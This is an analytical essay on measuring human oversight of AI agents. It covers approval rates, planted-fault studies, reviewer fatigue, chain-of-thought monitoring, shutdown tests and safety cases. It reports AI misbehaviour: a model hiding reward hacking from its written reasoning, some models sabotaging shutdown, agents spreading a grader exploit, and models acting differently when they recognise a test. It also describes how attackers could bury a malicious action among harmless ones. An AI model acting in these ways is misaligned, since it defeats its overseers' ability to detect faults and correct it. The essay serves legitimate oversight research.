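Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

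Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed their method of supervision. Instead of checking each action in advance, they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But the higher interruption rate is fairly weak evidence that experienced users catch more faults:

- Many interruptions are not objections. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.
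- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.
- People who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. Some of the difference between new and experienced users could therefore come from who stayed.

Even a perfect record of interruptions would not show how many of the other 91% of turns contained something worth stopping.

Human involvement also seems to be lowest on the most complex work. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

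The best-known figure is the approval rate for permission prompts, which was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Either rate could result from attentive users supervising a well-behaved agent, or from users who approve whatever appears.

Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the requests are dangerous. One user reads every request and refuses the ten dangerous ones along with twenty harmless ones. Another refuses thirty at random, and on average stops fewer than one dangerous action. Both have an approval rate of 97%. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which requests should have been refused, which the log does not record.

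The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to automatically allow some commands. If the least careful users are the most likely to switch the prompts off, the 97% approval rate comes from a relatively careful group.

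On the other hand, users can sometimes still object after approving an action. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version. Users probably rejected some of the rest and dropped some because their plans changed. A later objection cannot recall an email or restore a deleted database, but Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its wider sample were irreversible.

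Agents also pause to ask questions. Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these pauses an important kind of oversight. They can prevent mistakes, but the agent chooses when to pause, so a supervisor who relied on them alone would be like a court that heard only the cases the government chose to bring.

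*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of code review records, found that people reviewing agents' code became more likely to approve it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents were reliable, felt pressure to approve from a growing backlog, or stopped looking carefully. The drop in comments seems to favour the last explanation, since a reviewer can trust an agent more and still inspect its code as closely. But if the agents made fewer mistakes later on, careful reviewers would also have had less to comment on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

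### Experiments with planted faults

A planted fault is an error or overreach that researchers insert to see whether an overseer catches it. Because they planted the faults, the researchers know every time someone should have objected. Studies that follow every statute from enactment come close to this for courts, but they cannot establish which statutes judges should have struck down.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

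The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise a low figure, because it was promoting auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people out. He asks for more independent confirmation of a different claim, that auto mode also defeats attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

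These testers approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands, so if ordinary users behave at all like them, a 97% approval rate is not reassuring.

People did much better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

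One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. Members of a third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Human approves each action | AI model reviews first | User writes standing rules |
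|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching requests shown to them | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Requests they approved | 96 | 142 | 133 |
| Approval rate | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreaching actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The first group was clearly paying some attention, because its members allowed 94% of the necessary actions and only 40% of the overreaching ones. The third group's 66.8% is not directly comparable with the other approval rates, because these participants saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. The rate therefore leaves out anyone who had chosen "never". The last row of the table avoids this problem, and the standing rules did worst there too. Yan later recruited extra people for the third group alone, but the pattern was the same among those in the original random assignment. The gap between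 the second and third groups is less certain, since it was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even unasked, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Comparing approvals with the participants' own earlier answers is a better test. People in the third group approved 24 of 56 requests for actions to which they had said "never" before the simulated day. But no real money or private data was at risk, and people may guard their own bank accounts more carefully.

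Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, although the third group let about 60% of the overreach through.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read plain descriptions instead of technical commands and made at most 18 decisions. The assistant also overreached in more than a third of its actions, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. Real agents presumably overreach much less often, so a supervisor may be less alert when one does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use agents, criticizes oversight experiments more broadly because most rely on artificial checking tasks.

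### Missing a fault and feeling sure

Permission prompts usually give people only seconds to react. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people time to inspect finished work. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a fault that made an automatic check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the check. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

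In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Running the supplied example again might not expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so laziness does not explain most of the failures. But they often chose the wrong check, and in 23 tasks they chose a generic one, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, but in five of these they did not see what it meant.

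They recognised the defect from such evidence in the other thirty tasks and fixed it in 26 of them. They corrected 87% of the defects they recognised this way, but only 39% of all the silent defects. Carrubba and Gabel's example has a similar gap between obeyed rulings and corrected violations. Nobody in the programming study met with defiance, but a record of only the defects they noticed would have made their supervision look far better than it was.

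Asking the supervisors how confident they were would not have helped much either. Participants rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the failed tasks that had a valid rating. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a failed check, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall success rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

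More research does not always help a supervisor who already knows the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. After spending about 20 minutes researching each question online, they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

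Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, while someone who agreed with the model every time would have scored 75%. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 of the others. A group of ten is only weak evidence that seeing the answer did harm, but the result suggests that some people could have judged the questions better on their own.

In the same paper's other experiment, 192 people discussed questions with an older model, GPT-3.5. Their accuracy afterwards was 71%, again below the 75% benchmark for the AI alone. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers, which appeared to help when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

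These experiments concern answers rather than actions, and today's models are much more capable than the ones tested. Their greater capability makes agreeing with them safer on average, but it also makes supervision harder to judge from results. If a model is right 99% of the time, a supervisor who approves everything without checking will also be right 99% of the time.

### When more prompts make supervision worse

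Asking people to approve more actions might seem safer, but their attention is limited. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have made C reviews, and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If C is 25, a reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65 or more.

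Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. An automated guard scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the guard sent all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. The guard let some dangerous actions pass without review, but the reviewer was fresher for the rest.

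An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, fifty harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success if the guard sent most routine actions for review.

Turan assumed that reviewers get worse with fatigue and did not measure this in real people. The harm from too many prompts follows from that assumption, and the exact figures depend on how fast reviewers get worse. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the general idea, but it also suggests that assuming a fresh reviewer is perfect is much too optimistic.

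In the threshold model, a court never increases the number of its orders that are obeyed by issuing fewer of them. But a tired supervisor may stop more dangerous actions in total after receiving fewer requests.

### Silence without fear

A supervisor who overlooks a silent defect often doesn't know there was anything to avoid, unlike the justices who knowingly avoided *Naim v. Naim*, including Frankfurter, who wrote down his reasons. Nobody in these experiments appears to have kept quiet because they expected the agent to disobey. AI developers may sometimes hold back an instruction because they expect a model to evade it, but that is a separate problem.

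People sometimes raise no objection because they don't know enough to object. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, and that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Other people stay silent because they trust the result. One of Dissanayake's participants said that when the tests and the automatic check passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Some people decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more important tasks would have received more checking, which is reasonable.

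The objections that people make when supervising AI agents are a biased sample, like a cautious court's orders. They mostly concern faults that are easy to see, which are probably also easier to fix.

The remedies differ, though, because a court that fears defiance needs allies, such as voters who would punish a government for ignoring it, while a distracted programmer already has an agent that will stop when told to and needs time, information and a reason to look. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers to slow users down at important moments and help them keep track of what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep up their skills, since people who rarely do a task themselves become worse at checking it. These proposals come from earlier research on automation, so it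 is less certain how well they would work with today's agents.

Supervision may work better when agents ask people about bigger decisions. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may read plans more carefully, although a plan also gives a careful reader more to disagree with.

Standing rules help only if people use them to decide in advance. In Yan's study, every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants in the standing-rules group chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was sensible enough for people who did not know what the assistant would do, but they then had to decide on each action later, and they often said yes.

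Auto mode uses a classifier to make most of these decisions for the user. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. Recchia's participants, by contrast, read the model's argument before they began their research. But in an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded the user's authorisation. Anthropic said then that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

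Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users may choose different modes for different work, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans in August 2026. As people see fewer prompts, their approval rate will be an even poorer measure of how well they supervise. A company could test their supervision by regularly planting faults in ordinary work, including subtle ones, and keeping them rare enough that people don't start looking for them. It could do this safely by copying Anthropic's experiment, which changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran when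 a tester approved it.

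## Instructions AI developers hold back and tests of correction

Programmers who approve an agent's dangerous command have usually missed the danger. Companies that train AI models sometimes face a choice more like a judge's, because they know what a model is doing wrong but expect one way of correcting it to backfire.

Google has adopted a policy of this kind for its models' written reasoning. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers check this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. During training, a grader scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This can reward shortcuts, such as passing the automatic checks on a program without fixing the fault the model was asked to repair. Developers call this reward hacking, and the model often describes the plan in its reasoning.

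### Why Google leaves written reasoning unpenalised

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not take fewer of them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's full safety report. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

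If the 26% rise means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The size of the effect could be quite different in a full-scale model.

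A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Giving them up costs it the higher grade, so training may favour silence. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the general problem. Suppose an agent gains an extra reward g by breaking a safety rule, and a monitor detects the violation with probability d and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the rule pays on average when

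g > dP.

As a made-up example, if g is 10, P is 30 and the monitor catches half of all violations, the expected penalty is 15 and the agent does better by obeying. If further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor and d falls to 0.2, the expected penalty is only 6 and the agent does better by breaking the rule. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but starts a contest in which developers might not be able to tolerate even one loss.

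Developers have a lot to lose if a model's reasoning becomes unreliable. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2025, found that reading this reasoning can catch reward hacking far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when the monitor is weaker than the model it checks. Making the monitor part of the training reward also improved behaviour when the pressure was light. But the blogger Zvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that under enough pressure, models learn to hide their intentions, and the developer ends up "training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". Google cited its accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

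This resembles the US Supreme Court's decision to avoid *Naim v. Naim*, a course Justice Frankfurter urged to protect the school desegregation ruling. Google similarly gives up one correction to protect its ability to see what its models are doing, which it values more. In the threshold model, losing that evidence would be part of the harm from a failed order.

However, the justices withheld the ruling itself, whereas Google still objects to shortcuts and gives up only one way of discouraging them. A court that avoids a case also usually fears open defiance, while Google wants to avoid a model that only appears to have obeyed.

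A court improves its compliance record by avoiding orders that might be defied, but Google's restraint makes its model look worse. When Google leaves the model's reasoning alone, admissions of shortcuts stay visible, whereas a model that has learned to leave them out looks better. A company that did penalise reasoning might therefore publish better figures for a model that behaved worse.

Even unpenalised reasoning can omit shortcuts a model took. At the start of Google's run, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was very good at controlling what its reasoning showed. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for it did not yet exist.

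### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

An overseer can also fail to keep a correction in place because people depend on the system. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including the popular GPT-4o. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

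Within days, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he admitted the company had underestimated how much users valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. OpenAI restored the model for paying users and raised usage limits. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company also promised a warmer tone and more customisation. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after most users had moved to newer models.

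GPT-4o did not resist its removal, so a count of how often AI systems accepted a shutdown would record it as perfect compliance. Yet OpenAI could not keep it switched off for even a week, because the public resisted. In the survey experiments on courts, voters could strengthen an overseer by punishing a government that defied it, but in this case the overseer was OpenAI, and its customers punished it for using its authority.

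The comparison with courts is fairly loose, though. OpenAI issued its order and then reversed it, whereas a cautious court never issues one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to give way, since people were cancelling their subscriptions, and it may have decided that they were right. Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. OpenAI had not withdrawn the model for safety reasons, so the episode doesn't show that the company would restore an unsafe one.

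The events of August 2025 suggest how a selection effect could develop. A company that remembers them may hesitate before withdrawing another popular model. If it withdraws only models that few people will miss, all of its withdrawals may succeed, but that record would not show whether it could still withdraw a model that millions of people relied on.

### Three systems that are harder to correct

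Suppose a developer replaces its AI system twice, and each new system is a little less willing to accept correction than the last. Like the timid court in the threshold model, the developer gives an order only if it thinks the chance of obedience is above 0.8. The chances of obedience are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the first system, from 0 to 0.9 for the second, and from 0 to 0.85 for the third.

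If the highest chance is m, the developer gives an order on a share (m − 0.8)/m of occasions and can expect a compliance rate of (m + 0.8)/2. The product of the two is the share of all occasions that end in an obeyed order. The table shows the results for 1,000 occasions with each system.

| | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of obedience | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
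| Average chance over all occasions | 50% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Orders the developer gives | 200 | 111 | 59 |
| Orders the system obeys | 180 | 94 | 49 |
| Orders the system defies | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Compliance rate | 90% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Obeyed orders as a share of occasions | 18% | 9.4% | 4.9% |

The compliance rate falls by only 7.5 percentage points, which a company might dismiss as a small setback, but the number of successful corrections falls by almost three-quarters. The number of defied orders also halves, so a company that tracked incidents of disobedience would see an improvement. If the highest chance of compliance fell to 0.8, the developer would give no orders and therefore have no incidents.

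Most of the damage comes from the developer's caution. The system's average willingness to obey across all occasions falls only from 50% to 42.5%, but the losses are concentrated at the top of the range, the only part the developer uses.

The numbers in this illustration are invented and are not a forecast. More capable systems may be easier to correct, and a developer can retrain a disobedient system, while a court has no such power over a government. Real developers would also sometimes misjudge the chance of obedience, as judges do.

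### Orders that testers assign

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the orders themselves. If a tester in the example gave an order on each of a random set of occasions, the three systems would obey 50%, 45% and 42.5% of the orders. The tester would see how the systems respond to orders the developer had been too cautious to give.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested how models respond to an order they seldom receive in ordinary use. It gave models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic a series of basic maths problems. After the third, it warned the model that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. In one version, Palisade also told the model to allow the shutdown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that some OpenAI models avoided shutdown and might sabotage it even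 after being told to allow it. Those models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because every model received the same order in the same situation.

Testers also know how many orders they gave. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

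Because the total number of agents is known, we can calculate that 86% obeyed. But the agents could learn from one another, so they were not 100 separate trials. If none had found the flaw, all 100 might have appeared obedient, and a trick that spread more easily might have produced far more cheating. Repeating the whole experiment would therefore be more informative than adding another hundred agents to it.

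Tests are much easier to repeat on AI systems than on governments. A government remembers how its last confrontation with a court ended, and that memory may change the next one. A tester can start each trial with a copy of the model that has no memory of the previous trial. Detecting rare refusals still takes many trials, because a model that refuses 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of obeying 100 independent orders in a row.

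Assigning the orders in a test removes the bias from the developer's choice of instructions only if the tester doesn't also choose them selectively. A company that tests its model on a hundred trivial instructions will get a misleadingly high compliance rate, as a court does when it asks for little. The test should use corrections that an overseer might need to make, including those that would interrupt a task or prevent the model from reaching its goal.

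### When a model recognises the test

A test is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behavior if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently during it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reported in 2026 that some newer models more often remark that they are being tested. It has also warned that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

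Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. It found that such reasoning increased during training, in games and ability tests as well as alignment tests. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, since a model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway. But Apollo points out that a model needs metagaming to get around monitoring or safety training.

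According to Baum, if a model can tell training exercises that teach safety rules from those that reward finishing a job, it may learn to follow the rules only in the first kind. It could then answer questions about the rules perfectly and still break them when doing a job.

A model's ability to recognise tests could badly distort the results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and obeys 99% of orders when it recognises the test and 60% when it does not. Its score will be about 91%, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912. In ordinary use, where it sees no sign of a test, it obeys only 60%. Repeating the same tests a thousand times would make the 91% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

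Testers can compare trials in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with trials in which it does not. This helps, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, just as the model in Google's run took many shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's decision not to penalise reasoning is valuable here too, because a model penalised for mentioning tests could stop mentioning them while still recognising them.

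### An untested assumption about human oversight

Companies sometimes rely on human oversight when arguing that a model is safe, without testing that oversight. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That would require the model to understand its own situation and be as good at acting secretly as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it fell short.

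Part of this argument rests on DeepMind's claim that humans under its ordinary oversight could not cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found no worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence for that claim, although DeepMind described its support as "threat modelling and examples". Instead they found a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company, and they called this "an intuitive analogy".

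A history without sabotage, like an empty court docket, is weak evidence that oversight works. Most employees presumably never try to sabotage their company, so the lack of disasters shows little about whether oversight would stop one who did.

The reviewers also offered counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would have succeeded, but they do show that severe harm can get past ordinary controls without any stealth.

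The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies can fail in the same way at once. The safety case also did not specify in practical terms who would check the model's work or how. The experiments with planted faults suggest that human reviewers may trust the system too readily or tire of alerts.

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and deliberately tried to show that the model was unsafe to use, which is a sensible way to review a safety case but not a neutral one. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They also praised its clarity and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. Their review shows DeepMind had not demonstrated that oversight would work, but it does not show that oversight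 would fail.

### The instructions nobody counts

None of these studies measures the instructions that people consider giving an AI system but then withhold. Google's policy is one documented example, but it doesn't show how often developers withhold instructions for fear that a model will evade them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which avoids the need for such a count. This is close to measuring an overseer's power by the difference it makes to conduct. It is difficult to apply, because researchers would have to estimate how much harm the system would have done without the oversight. The framework also warns of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

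A company could study withheld instructions more directly by having its staff list every correction they wanted to make before each round of training or deployment. The staff would record which ones they dropped and whether the reason was cost, a change of mind or an expectation that the model would evade the instruction. They could then give a random sample of the dropped instructions to copies of the model in a sealed environment. If the copies obeyed most of them, the staff had been too cautious, but if the copies evaded them, the company's ordinary compliance rate overstated how reliably the model accepts correction. Courts cannot test risky rulings in this way, although the company's results would still depend on whether the model recognised the test.

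### Systems that need little correction

A model may also receive few corrections because it behaves well. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Dragan and Popa say that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

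Agreement is a more plausible explanation for obedience in AI systems than in governments, because developers train a model to behave as they want, while courts cannot shape what a government wants. If the training succeeds, developers will give fewer orders and the model will obey nearly all of them. Those orders will have little effect on its day-to-day conduct, but nobody will be worse off for that.

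The number of orders alone can't distinguish this success from the decline in the three-system example. A developer gives fewer orders to a well-aligned model because fewer are needed, but in the example the need stays the same. Researchers should therefore look for faults that nobody corrected. They should find them by inspecting what the model did, because Google's run shows that a model's reasoning can look cleaner while its conduct gets worse. The reported fall in cheating is good evidence of improvement if testers checked the models' work this way.

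Good behaviour also leaves fewer chances to find out whether correction works. Suppose a model needs correcting on only ten of 10,000 occasions and obeys all ten orders. A model that refused 26% of corrections would still have about a 5% chance of obeying all ten. The orders may also have concerned honest mistakes, and would then not meet Staton and Moore's condition that the other side would have preferred to disobey.

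The most useful tests for a model that rarely needs correcting would give it orders that conflict with what it is trying to do, such as to stop a long task just before it succeeds. If the model reliably obeyed these orders, without signs that it had recognised the test, its developers would have much better reason to believe they could correct it when they needed to.
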